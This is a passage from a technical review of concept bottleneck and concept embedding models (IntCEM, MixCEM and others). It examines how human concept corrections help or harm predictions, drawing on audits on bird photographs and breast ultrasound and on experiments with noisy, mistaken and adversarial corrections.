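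The table shows two invented models that receive the same corrections on the same photographs.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting loss | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Harm | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Useful gain | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Corrected loss | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Corrections do a third as much harm in model B as in model A, but B's corrected loss is 0.07 higher. Of this difference, 0.04 existed before any correction. The other 0.03 comes from B's weaker response, which reduces harm by 0.04 but useful gain by 0.07.

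A worse start can also make corrections look more useful than they are. Suppose retraining raises A's starting loss from 0.70 to 0.74 and leaves its corrected loss at 0.66. Corrections now lower the loss by 0.08 instead of 0.04, so they seem twice as useful, although the loss after correction is the same.

Some harm is unavoidable even for an ideal model. Irregular shapes are more common among malignant breast lesions than benign ones. If a person truthfully confirms that a benign lesion has an irregular shape, a good model should raise its estimate of the risk of cancer, and its loss on that image goes up. When the loss is the NLL, the net benefit of correcting a set of concepts S is

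G − H = I(Y; C_S | X) + K₀ − K₁.

The first term is the information that the true concept values give about the label beyond what the image gives. K₀ and K₁ measure how far the model's probabilities are from the best possible ones before and after the correction. The first term is the same for every model, so a model can have a larger net benefit because its predictions are better after the correction (a lower K₁) or because they were worse before it (a higher K₀).

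If a model starts from the same predictions as the ideal predictor but corrections do it less harm, its useful gain from corrections must also be smaller, by at least the difference in harm.

### How the audit compares two models

In the first analysis, both models receive identical corrections on identical images. Their concept predictions may still differ, and a correction can change more when the prediction was wrong. A second analysis of the ultrasound data therefore uses corrections only for concepts that both models got wrong.

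The next control gives both models the same starting prediction. Suppose model A's logit for "malignant" on a scan is 0.5 and model B's is −0.2. Correcting the lesion's shape raises B's logit by 0.3, to 0.1. The audit adds 0.3 to A's starting logit and compares the result, 0.8, with A's own corrected logit. Any difference in loss must then come from how the two models respond to the correction.

A hospital can't base its choice of model on this comparison, because nobody would use a model that combines A's start with B's response. Lai and colleagues therefore also compare the models from their own starts and report how much of the difference in loss existed before any correction.

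The last control rescales each response by multiplying the change in the logits by a factor β, which leaves the uncorrected prediction the same. With β = 0.5, the change of 0.3 becomes 0.15. The researchers choose β for each model on separate data so that both models cause the same harm there, then compare harm, useful gain and NLL on test data. If a training method lowers harm only by weakening the response, an ordinary model should do equally well once its response is rescaled. Some tests use one β for all concepts, and others use one per concept.

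For the CUB tests, the researchers set a margin of 0.0005 nat in advance. They call two models equivalent only if the 95% confidence intervals for the differences in harm, useful gain and NLL all lie within that margin.

### Average-case and worst-case training on breast ultrasound

The ultrasound study uses 199 groups of images from a private collection and two public datasets, BUSI (452 images) and BUS-BRA (732 cases). The label is benign or malignant. The concepts fall into six fields that radiologists use to describe a lesion: shape, margin, orientation, echo pattern, calcifications and the appearance of the tissue behind it. For BUS-BRA, two specialists annotated the images independently, without knowing the diagnosis, and a senior reader settled their disagreements.

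Lai and colleagues trained concept embedding models with each of two objectives. CorrectiveMean minimises the average label loss over the possible correction states of each training image, while CorrectiveWorst minimises only the highest of those losses. If an image has losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 in three states, its CorrectiveMean loss is 0.5 and its CorrectiveWorst loss is 1.0. Lowering the 0.2 to 0.1 would not reduce the CorrectiveWorst loss, which may be why models trained with that objective learn to gain less from helpful corrections.

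They trained both versions on each dataset, each pair of datasets and all three together, using four data splits and six random seeds, for a total of 336 models. They tested every model on all three datasets, which gave 21 comparisons of the two versions. In each comparison, both versions started from CorrectiveMean's predictions, and a program tried all 62 ways of correcting some but not all of the six fields.

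CorrectiveWorst caused less harm than CorrectiveMean in all 21 comparisons, but its useful gain fell by more than its harm did, and its corrected NLL was 0.009 to 0.179 nat higher. The table shows the three cases where training and testing used the same single dataset, with arrows pointing from CorrectiveMean to CorrectiveWorst.

| Dataset | Harm | Useful gain | Rise in corrected NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
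| Private collection | 0.022 → 0.014 | 0.043 → 0.025 | 0.009 |
| BUSI | 0.055 → 0.035 | 0.113 → 0.074 | 0.019 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.101 → 0.062 | 0.219 → 0.146 | 0.034 |

Harm and useful gain both fell by 33% to 41%, as one would expect from a weaker response to corrections. CorrectiveMean's useful gain was about twice its harm, so similar percentage cuts reduced gain by more than they reduced harm.

A weaker response isn't the whole explanation, however. When f was linear and both versions were rescaled to equal harm, CorrectiveMean still had the lower corrected NLL on both public datasets at the three highest of the five harm levels. When f had a hidden layer, the difference on BUS-BRA was indistinguishable from zero.

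Harm can also be a misleading way to choose between models. In an exploratory test on BUS-BRA with a linear f, a program corrected two fields per case, again from CorrectiveMean's start. CorrectiveWorst had less harm in 22 of 24 pairs but lower NLL in only 4. With the models chosen by harm, corrections broke fewer right answers (by 0.7% of all cases) but also fixed fewer wrong ones (by 2.6%).

### How far the ultrasound result reaches

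The models in this study predict concepts poorly. On BUS-BRA, always guessing the most common value was more accurate than the models for every field. For the lesion's margin, that guess was right 60% of the time, while CorrectiveMean was right 27% of the time.

Worst-case training raised corrected NLL mostly in the cases with the poorest concept predictions. On BUS-BRA, CorrectiveMean got at most a third of the fields right in 18% of cases. In those cases, CorrectiveWorst's corrected NLL was 0.141 nat higher than CorrectiveMean's, which accounts for about three quarters of the average rise. In the 31% of cases where more than two thirds of the fields were right, the difference was −0.011 nat, with an interval that includes zero. Worst-case training might therefore raise corrected NLL little or not at all for a model with good concept predictions.

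The 21 comparisons are also closely related, since they share images and models. On the private collection, single-seed results ranged from −0.007 to +0.025 nat. The largest rise, 0.179 nat, came from models tested on a dataset they had not trained on, where they separated benign from malignant lesions only slightly better than chance.

The comparison also depends on which predictions the models start from. With equal harm and a hidden layer in f, CorrectiveWorst had the lower corrected NLL on BUS-BRA when both versions started from CorrectiveWorst's predictions. The difference was 0.014 nat at the middle harm level. When each linear model kept its own start, the intervals for the difference in corrected NLL included zero on both public datasets. Before any correction, CorrectiveWorst separated benign from malignant lesions slightly better on BUS-BRA, with an AUC of 0.728 compared with 0.714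 for the other version. The study is good evidence that less harm can come with less help, but it doesn't show that worst-case training produces a worse model overall.

One test used 146 cases from BUS-BRA patients who had played no part in development. After rescaling to equal harm, CorrectiveWorst's corrected NLL was 0.008 nat higher, with an interval from −0.001 to +0.021. The direction matches the main result, but the true difference could be zero.

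### L_mono and the loss before any correction

To test L_mono, Lai and colleagues repeated Verghese and colleagues' experiment on CUB with 80 newly generated sets of 50 concepts. They used the same kind of image features, hybrid CBM and loss weights, and compared models trained with L_int alone to models trained with both L_int and L_mono.

The original finding replicated. L_mono lowered the maximum partial harm and the share of harmful orders in all 80 sets, by amounts close to those first reported, and accuracy before correction fell by only 0.06 points. But L_mono also raised NLL, which the original comparison did not report, in all 80 sets. The increase was 0.011 nat both before correction and on average over partly corrected states, and 0.012 nat with every concept corrected.

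Part of this rise comes from poorly calibrated confidence. Dividing all of a model's logits by a single number, chosen on validation data, cut the rise in starting loss to about 0.005 nat at each stage. That is small, but still more than the 0.004 nat by which L_mono reduced maximum partial harm.

Without the adjustment for confidence, L_mono raised the loss in the worst partly corrected state by 0.007 nat. Harm still fell because L_mono raised the starting loss even more, by 0.011 nat. With the adjustment, the change in the worst state's loss was indistinguishable from zero. L_mono therefore reduced the measured harm without improving the worst partly corrected predictions.

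The result is consistent with the known weakness of L_mono, that a model can also reduce the penalty by raising the loss before a correction. The other training losses discourage this, but L_mono had 100 times their weight.

Smaller weights did less damage. The researchers retrained the models on ten concept sets with three seeds each. The table shows changes relative to training with L_int alone, in thousandths of a nat, without the adjustment for confidence. The fourth column is the sum of the second and third, because the highest loss equals the starting loss plus the largest rise.

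| Weight of L_mono | Maximum partial harm | Starting NLL | Highest NLL in a sampled state | Average NLL, partly corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.42 | +0.25 | −0.17 | −0.03 |
| 3 | −1.19 | +0.90 | −0.29 | +0.10 |
| 10 | −2.92 | +3.25 | +0.33 | +1.31 |
| 30 | −3.97 | +6.51 | +2.54 | +4.74 |
| 100 | −4.22 | +12.13 | +7.91 | +12.00 |

At weights of 1 and 3, the highest loss falls slightly and the average partly corrected NLL hardly changes. A weight of 10 achieves more than two thirds of the full reduction in harm, with about a ninth of the full rise in partly corrected NLL. Increasing the weight from 30 to 100 removes almost no further harm but more than doubles the rise in NLL.

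### Rescaling an ordinary model instead

To test how much of L_mono's effect comes from a weaker response to corrections, Lai and colleagues took the models trained with L_int alone and multiplied their responses by a single factor, typically about 0.13. This lowered their maximum partial harm to the level reached with L_mono. The rescaled models still had lower NLL than the L_mono models before, during and after correction. L_mono's one remaining advantage was that fewer correction orders were harmful, 45% compared with 61% for the rescaled models.

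In another test, they froze the uncorrected predictions and trained only the weights that determine how a corrected concept changes the species scores, so L_mono could lower harm only by changing the response to corrections. It cut the harm from single corrections to 8.5% of what it had been and the useful gain to 9.3%. When they rescaled both versions to equal harm, the average differences in harm, useful gain and NLL were within the margin of 0.0005 nat.

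That margin is about a quarter of the useful gain that remained, so the test could miss a modest advantage. It also covers only averages over single corrections. With one β per concept, 12% of the corrections had a harmful response in one version and a helpful one in the other, so L_mono does more than weaken the response, but its other effects didn't improve the average.

Ordinary models seem to respond too strongly to corrections. For models trained with L_int alone, the single factor that gave the lowest NLL after a correction was typically 0.36. For models trained with L_mono it was 3.6, so L_mono had weakened the response far too much. For independent CBMs without a residual, the best factor was typically 0.41. For joint CBMs it was zero, so corrections of any strength raised their loss.

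### Why penalising each rise can cost useful gain

L_mono penalises every rise in loss on a single example, including unavoidable ones. After training with L_mono, 83% of the remaining penalty on the training photographs came from corrections that lowered the average loss. For models trained without L_mono, the figure was already 40%. It may be higher with L_mono simply because L_mono removed the corrections that did harm on average.

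A simulation shows more directly how the penalty can worsen predictions. Three independent yes-or-no concepts determine the probability of a yes-or-no label, and the model sees noisy evidence for each concept. With the best linear f, each correction lowers the average loss by at least 0.011 nat, so there is no average harm to remove. Adding the penalty still raised NLL by 0.005 nat before correction and 0.019 nat after all three corrections. At penalty weights of 10 or more, f ignored the concepts altogether. A penalty on rises in the *average* loss would have left the best f unchanged.

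On CUB, Lai and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty with the plain label loss at the same randomly chosen, partly corrected states. This resembles RandInt, except that the number of corrected concepts varies over the whole range and the loss can't change the concept predictions. The replacement didn't lower the maximum partial harm on validation data, but it lowered the average partly corrected NLL by 0.005 to 0.007 nat. An evaluation that measured only harm would have missed this benefit, although this was the version that improved the corrected predictions.

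L_mono did not reliably reduce harm on BUS-BRA. With a weight of 1 and a shared start, it raised harm by 0.054 nat, and the interval only just excludes zero. Rescaling each model with one factor removed the difference in harm but left L_mono with a smaller useful gain. When the rescaling could also use a separate factor for each field, there was no clear difference.

### IntCEM against a CEM with the same random replacement

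To test IntCEM, Lai and colleagues trained it alongside a matched CEM. Both had the same encoder and linear f, and both used random replacement with probability 0.25 during training. The test isolates what IntCEM's learned policy and rollout loss add to random replacement, but it doesn't show whether random replacement itself helps.

The CUB experiments used frozen image features and ten sets of 50 concepts, with three seeds each. IntCEM's share of harmful orders was 12.6 percentage points lower (95% interval 4.6 to 14.9), but its maximum partial harm did not detectably change. Its partly corrected NLL was 0.012 nat higher (0.002 to 0.023). Someone who looked only at the share of harmful orders would prefer IntCEM, even though its partly corrected predictions were slightly worse on average.

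The table shows the starting predictions and the responses separately. The last three rows give IntCEM's corrected NLL minus the CEM's, after rescaling both to equal harm at the middle of the five levels. The CUB figures cover single corrections, and the BUS-BRA figures cover all partial corrections.

| | CUB | BUS-BRA |
|---|---|---|
| CEM, uncorrected NLL | 0.646 | 0.98 |
| IntCEM, uncorrected NLL | 0.662 | 0.68 |
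| Difference, each from its own start | +0.015 | −0.314 |
| Difference, both from the CEM's start | +0.00002 | +0.043 |
| Difference, both from IntCEM's start | −0.00004 | −0.049 |

On CUB, the whole difference was there before any correction. The two responses were practically equivalent from either start.

On BUS-BRA, IntCEM's training made it much better than the CEM in actual use, but again almost all of its lead came from its starting predictions, before any corrections. The CEM's starting NLL of 0.98 is very poor, since a model that gave every lesion a 50% chance of being malignant would score 0.69.

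Giving two models the same starting predictions isolates their responses to corrections, but the ranking of those responses depends on which model supplied the predictions. On each dataset, the model that supplied them also had the more useful response. A likely reason is that each model learns responses that suit its own errors, and these fit another model's errors less well. The 21 ultrasound comparisons all used CorrectiveMean's starting predictions, so they may have favoured it in the same way.

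### Whether this contradicts IntCEM's original curves

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that IntCEM was clearly more accurate than a CEM once people had corrected enough concepts. The audit on CUB doesn't refute this, because the two tests differed in almost every way. For example, they measured accuracy, while the audit measured NLL, which also depends on confidence.

The concepts also differed. The original experiments trained the whole image encoder and corrected groups of species-level concepts, while the audit used frozen features and noisy labels for individual photographs, and corrected one concept at a time. Correcting concepts like the audit's adds little, so an advantage in using corrections would be hard to detect.

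The settings may also have affected the results. The original study tuned the weight of the rollout loss for each task, whereas the audit used the published code's default settings on BUS-BRA and stopped training each model based on its own validation loss.

In both studies, IntCEM started out worse than the CEM on CUB. Before correction, its accuracy was about a point lower in the original experiment, and its NLL was slightly higher in the audit. Once corrections arrived, IntCEM made up for this by a wide margin in the original experiment but did not in the audit. Measuring NLL along the original curves, with the trained encoder and all 112 concepts, would show whether the metric or the set-up explains the difference.

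## Corrections in use that differ from those simulated in training

In both the original IntCEM experiments and the later audit, a program supplied only true concept values. Training also assumes that corrections are true, and it uses clean photographs. In practice, people make mistakes, and a new camera may add noise. A person may also see a concept that the encoder cannot detect.

### Deliberately wrong answers

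Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2023) also tested IntCEM with adversarial corrections, for which a program always supplied the wrong value. On both versions of CUB and on CelebA, accuracy dropped sharply after a few such corrections. It dropped even more when IntCEM's own policy chose the concepts, probably because the policy selects concepts that strongly affect the label, and wrong values for those concepts do the most damage.

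IntCEM treats false corrections as true because every correction in its training was true. Suppose the label always equals one concept, and the photograph gives no clue about it. An f trained on true corrections might assign a probability of 99.9% to the label that matches the correction. If the person making the corrections is right only 80% of the time, the average NLL is 1.38 nat, twice the 0.69 nat of an even guess. An f trained with a fifth of its corrections flipped would learn to assign 80% instead, for an average NLL of 0.50 nat.

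The concept vectors add to the problem. When a person wrongly confirms that a small bird is large, f receives that bird's "large" vector at full weight. Simulated corrections never give full weight to a small bird's "large" vector, so the label loss has hardly trained the vector for this case.

In the 2022 experiments, CEMs tolerated a few wrong corrections before their accuracy fell much. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the CEMs' vectors allow some error correction. But RandInt also supplies only true values, so CEMs can't have learned this tolerance from wrong corrections. They may respond less to corrections of any kind, as their flatter curves with true values suggest. Rescaling IntCEM's response to match the CEM's, as in the audit, would test this.

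### Answers that are right 80% of the time

*Measuring What Matters*, by Julian Skirzyński and colleagues, tests less extreme errors, using drawings of robots. The model has to classify each 32-by-32-pixel image as one of two types of robot. A known formula gives the probability of each type from the robot's body parts, and seven of these parts serve as concepts.

The researchers compared three sources of corrections. The first always gave the true value, and the second was a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time. The third was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which answered questions about a larger version of the image. A program asked for corrections only when they had more than a 20% chance of changing a robot's predicted type.

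The ordinary CBM's f learned from true values, and the CEM used RandInt at 0.25. The probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) represents each concept by a distribution over vectors. The energy-based CBM (ECBM) predicts the label from the image until the first correction and from the concepts afterwards. The table gives label accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten training runs, for true values, the expert and the language model, in that order.

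| Model | No corrections | Up to one concept | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5 | 91.8 / 88.6 / 83.9 | 92.0 / 86.0 / 83.6 |
| CEM | 84.2 | 87.8 / 85.4 / 82.3 | 89.2 / 84.6 / 82.1 |
| ProbCBM | 86.8 | 87.2 / 85.4 / 82.9 | 90.2 / 84.3 / 82.3 |
| ECBM | 87.3 | 85.0 / 84.4 / 84.0 | 91.0 / 85.4 / 84.7 |

One answer from the expert raises the CBM's accuracy by 4.1 points, but answers on all seven concepts raise it by only 1.5. The expert gets 1.4 of the seven wrong on average, and probably often overwrites a correct prediction. Every design does worse with the language model's answers than with no corrections.

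The language model is also right about 80% of the time overall, but it does no better than chance on whether the robot has knees. The encoder can't detect knees either, so this concept needs correcting most often. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the language model's and the expert's answers about knees, the CBM's accuracy after one correction rose from 83.9% to 88.5% with the language model and fell from 88.6% to 84.0% with the expert.

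They also report that the CBM gets 42% of the possible gain from the expert and 11% from the language model. These figures combine the seven-concept set with a second set that lacks a general concept for foot shape. The averages in their full table give shares of about 45% and 15% instead. The averages also don't show that the language model lowered the CBM's accuracy by 0.8 points on the first set and raised it by 2.9 on the second.

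In another of their tests, the program "corrected" a CEM's concepts with the model's own predictions, rounded to 0 or 1, which added no information. On the seven-concept set, the CEM's accuracy fell by 16.4 points on the robots chosen for correction. Rounding turns a guess of 0.51 into a certainty, which f then uses, and removes any information that the exact probability carried.

Losing that information can lower accuracy even when the supplied values are true. When the researchers trained a CBM on concepts labelled by CLIP instead of by the robot generator, its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% once the program had corrected every concept. On the robots chosen for correction, supplying true values lowered accuracy by 14.7 points on average, and rounding the model's own answers lowered it by 11.3. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore attribute the drop mainly to leakage.

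### Training on mistaken corrections

The program that simulates corrections could add mistakes by flipping some of the values it supplies. ECBM training already flips 20% of the concepts in 20% of the examples when it trains the link from concepts to label. With all concepts corrected, the ECBM still lost 5.6 points when the corrections came from the expert instead of the perfect source, compared with 6.0 for the CBM. On the second concept set it lost 10.1 points, more than any other design. This is weak evidence against flipping, because training flipped only 4% of the values, far fewer than the expert gets wrong. The ECBM also differs from the other models in many ways.

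Flipping every concept at the same rate would imitate the simulated expert but not the language model. To imitate a real source, the program would need an error rate for each concept, and ideally for each kind of image. Estimating these rates requires answers from the people who will use the model, which deferring CBMs also require.

Overwriting the prediction is also the wrong way to use an answer that may be mistaken. Suppose the encoder gives a hooked beak a probability of 95%, and a person who is right 80% of the time says that the beak isn't hooked. If the person's errors are independent of the encoder's, this answer divides the odds of a hooked beak by 4, from 19:1 to 4.75:1, which is a probability of 83%. An ordinary correction would set the probability to 0. Using the combined probability as the mixing weight, in training and in use, would keep both pieces of evidence.

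No fixed rate of wrong corrections in training would protect a model from an adversary without making it less responsive to honest people. If half the corrections were wrong, f would learn to ignore them, and if most were wrong, it would learn to treat them as evidence for the opposite.

### Leakage poisoning

Even a true correction can fail when the photograph is unlike the training photographs. In their 2025 paper on MixCEM, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added "salt and pepper" noise to test images, which turns scattered pixels black or white but leaves many concepts recognizable to a person, and then set the concepts to their true values. Once every concept was correct, an ordinary CBM was as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones, but a CEM remained much less accurate on the noisy ones.

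The difference arises because a correction inserts a fixed number in an ordinary CBM but a vector computed from the photograph in a CEM. After a full correction, the CBM's f therefore receives the same input for a noisy photograph of a raven as for a clean one. In the CEM, noise in the photograph changes the vector. The researchers call this leakage poisoning, because the noise corrupts the extra information that makes the vector useful on clean photographs.

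A correction can then make the prediction worse. Suppose the "large" vector for a clean image of a raven adds 2 points to the score for "raven", but noise changes the vector so that it subtracts 1 point instead. If the encoder gives "large" a probability of 0.2, the vector subtracts only 0.2 points. When a person correctly confirms that the bird is large, the probability becomes 1 and the vector subtracts the full point.

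Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After a person corrects some concepts, a model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that uses only those concept values, whatever the photograph looks like. Once every concept is corrected, an ordinary CBM can meet this standard by using nothing else from the photograph, but then it can't make up for missing concepts.

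### How much IntCEM leaks

IntCEM uses the same kind of vectors and leaks more than a CEM on most tasks. The table gives the oracle impurity scores from the 2023 paper, where higher scores mean more leakage.

| Task | IntCEM | CEM | Joint CBM, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | 45.9% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| CUB, 22 concepts | 38.8% | 42.1% | 27.8% |
| CelebA | 50.9% | 40.6% | 29.7% |
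| MNIST-Add | 31.0% | 28.3% | 13.1% |
| MNIST-Add, incomplete | 36.7% | 34.1% | 13.3% |

On the full version of CUB, IntCEM and CEM differ by about one and a half times the larger of their standard deviations across training runs. On the 22-concept version, where the CEM leaks more, they differ by about one times the larger standard deviation. The difference is clearer on the digit tasks and CelebA, where it is at least twice the larger standard deviation.

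Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that this leakage helps IntCEM respond to corrections. They suggest it may be a healthy by-product of richer concept representations, though it may also make those representations harder to interpret.

The score only partly supports this interpretation, because it measures information about the other labelled concepts, while IntCEM's high accuracy on CelebA must depend on facial details that none of the six concepts describe.

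More leakage doesn't necessarily mean more poisoning. On noisy photographs, IntCEM responded to corrections better than the CEM did. In two-dimensional projections, IntCEM's vectors after a full correction also stayed closer to those of clean photographs than the CEM's did. Training on sequences of corrections may give some protection against noise, although IntCEM's loss has no term for this.

### How MixCEM drops leaked information

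MixCEM divides each concept vector into a part that is the same for every photograph and a part that depends on the photograph. Write uᵢ⁺ for the shared part of the "present" vector and wᵢ⁺ for the part computed from the image. The vector is then

vᵢ⁺ = uᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(pᵢ)) · wᵢ⁺

and likewise for "absent". H(pᵢ) is the entropy of the predicted probability in bits, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when pᵢ is 0.5. At a probability of 0.97, the photograph's part keeps 81% of its size, and at 0.6 it keeps only 3%. This helps with noisy images because concept predictions are usually less certain on them. A correction changes only the mixing weight, so a person's answer doesn't bring the dropped information back.

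During training, the program also sets some of the photograph-dependent parts to zero at random, so that f learns to work without them. After training, it recalibrates the concept probabilities so that they reflect the model's real uncertainty. In use, it samples 50 versions with different parts set to zero and averages their predictions.

The gate can fail when the encoder is confidently wrong, because the corrupted part then stays at nearly full size. It may also discard good information from a clean photograph if the encoder is uncertain about a concept.

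### MixCEM with and without corrections

Without corrections, MixCEM performs similarly to a CEM on clean photographs. Each cell gives label accuracy followed by mean concept AUC, both in per cent and averaged over three runs. The incomplete version of AwA2 keeps about a tenth of the concepts, and CIFAR-10 uses 143 concepts that a program labelled.

| Task | CEM | IntCEM | MixCEM |
|---|---|---|---|
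| CUB, 112 concepts | 76.7 / 89.6 | 73.3 / 84.3 | 76.5 / 88.0 |
| CUB, incomplete | 74.4 / 89.4 | 72.6 / 88.0 | 74.5 / 87.2 |
| AwA2, 85 concepts | 91.1 / 94.8 | 89.5 / 84.3 | 89.9 / 93.4 |
| AwA2, incomplete | 90.1 / 96.0 | 88.7 / 95.1 | 88.7 / 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.1 / 73.7 | 78.5 / 66.8 | 78.6 / 72.5 |
| CelebA | 34.9 / 87.8 | 36.9 / 88.1 | 35.6 / 87.5 |

MixCEM is at most about 1.4 points less accurate than the CEM. Its concept AUC is lower on every task, by up to 2.1 points. MixCEM did about as well as IntCEM or better when a program corrected random concepts on clean photographs. It also trained faster because its training needs no sequences of corrections.

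The largest differences appeared on noisy photographs. On the incomplete version of AwA2, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that MixCEM, after corrections, outperformed the CEM by up to about 48% and IntCEM by up to about 41%. MixCEM usually met their minimum standard, except on CIFAR-10 and along a short stretch of the CelebA curve, where they suspect errors in the concept labels. They found similar advantages with blurred, shrunken and distorted images.

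Before any correction, the gate helps much less. On the incomplete version of CUB, with noise in 5% of the pixels, MixCEM classified 29.7% of the birds correctly and the CEM 24.1%. Both classified about 74% correctly on clean photographs. Even after corrections, MixCEM did not always regain its clean accuracy when concepts were missing. A person also can't correct a concept that the noise has made unreadable.

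Adding noise to some training photographs before simulating corrections would be a simpler change. It would train the vectors and f on the same situation, but perhaps only for the kinds of noise the experimenters had thought of. MixCEM's random dropping covers more cases because it imitates the loss of leaked information, whatever the cause.

Simulated corrections can't help when an unfamiliar input has a feature that no concept describes. In the second concept set of Skirzyński and colleagues, six concepts name the foot types seen in training, but 40% of the test robots have feet of another type. The correct value of all six concepts is false for these robots, a combination that never occurs in training. With every concept corrected, the CBM was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. A CEM's vectors contained the missing foot shape, but f had learned to use it only for the familiar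 types, so an additional concept is needed for these robots.

### The incentive already in MixCEM's loss

MixCEM's loss adds a third term, the prior error, to the usual label and concept losses. This is the label loss when f receives only the shared vectors, uᵢ⁺ for each concept that is truly present and uᵢ⁻ for each absent one. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed it to make the model robust, but they argue that it also teaches the model to respond to corrections, because it penalises a wrong label when every concept has its correct value.

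The prior error is closely related to L_int, but L_int lets f use the residual alongside the true concepts, so a residual that already identifies the species can keep L_int low. The prior error removes everything that depends on the photograph, so only better use of the concepts can reduce it. On the full version of CUB, where all birds of a species share their concept values, f receives at most 200 different inputs when the prior error is computed. If the concept set is incomplete, the prior error can't fall to zero.

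The strongest evidence for their view is that MixCEM still responded strongly to corrections when they set the weight of the concept loss to zero, as long as the prior error kept a positive weight. The small gain from RandInt in MixCEM also supports their view.

### When the encoder cannot detect a concept

Some concepts, such as the robots' knees at low resolution, are clear to a person but can't be detected by the encoder. Correcting such a concept in a ProbCBM changes almost nothing, even though corrections should be most valuable here. Skirzyński and colleagues found that the model's learned vectors for "present" and "absent" become nearly identical for these concepts.

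This happens because a ProbCBM trains the two vectors only to detect the concept, by comparing them with a vector computed from the image. If the image gives no clue about the concept, the concept loss is lowest when the model predicts the base rate for every image. When the concept is present half the time, the model can do this by putting both vectors in the same place, since every image is then equally close to both. Replacing one vector with the other then barely changes the input to f.

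To measure the effect, the researchers made one robot type rare, so always guessing the common type is right 87.5% of the time. The type depends on three concepts, and the encoder detects two of them no better than chance. The table gives label accuracy with true corrections, averaged over four runs.

| Model | None | Up to one concept | Up to three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 83.9% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
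| CEM | 86.4% | 93.2% | 93.3% | 95.9% |
| ProbCBM | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.2% | 91.6% |

RandInt lets the CEM avoid this problem. If the encoder can only output 0.5, then without replacements both vectors receive the same gradient, half of G, on every image, so the label loss never moves them apart. With a replacement, the vector that matches the true value receives all of G, so the two vectors come to encode what the concept's presence and absence imply for the label. The concept loss doesn't make the vectors similar, because the CEM's scoring function can return 0.5 for two very different vectors.

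Simulated corrections can therefore cover undetectable concepts, as long as the label loss trains the vectors that a correction inserts. The ProbCBMs also used a replacement probability of 0.25, but this did not prevent the failure.

Skirzyński and colleagues did not test IntCEM or MixCEM. IntCEM should behave like the CEM, because it trains its vectors on true values in the same way. In MixCEM, a probability of 0.5 removes the part of the vector that depends on the photograph, but the prior error has trained the remaining shared part to predict the label from true values.

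Choosing f by its accuracy without corrections can undo this benefit. On the more balanced robot task, the researchers forced the CBM's weight for knees to zero. Accuracy before corrections rose because f no longer relied on a prediction no better than chance. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model, which ended up more accurate.
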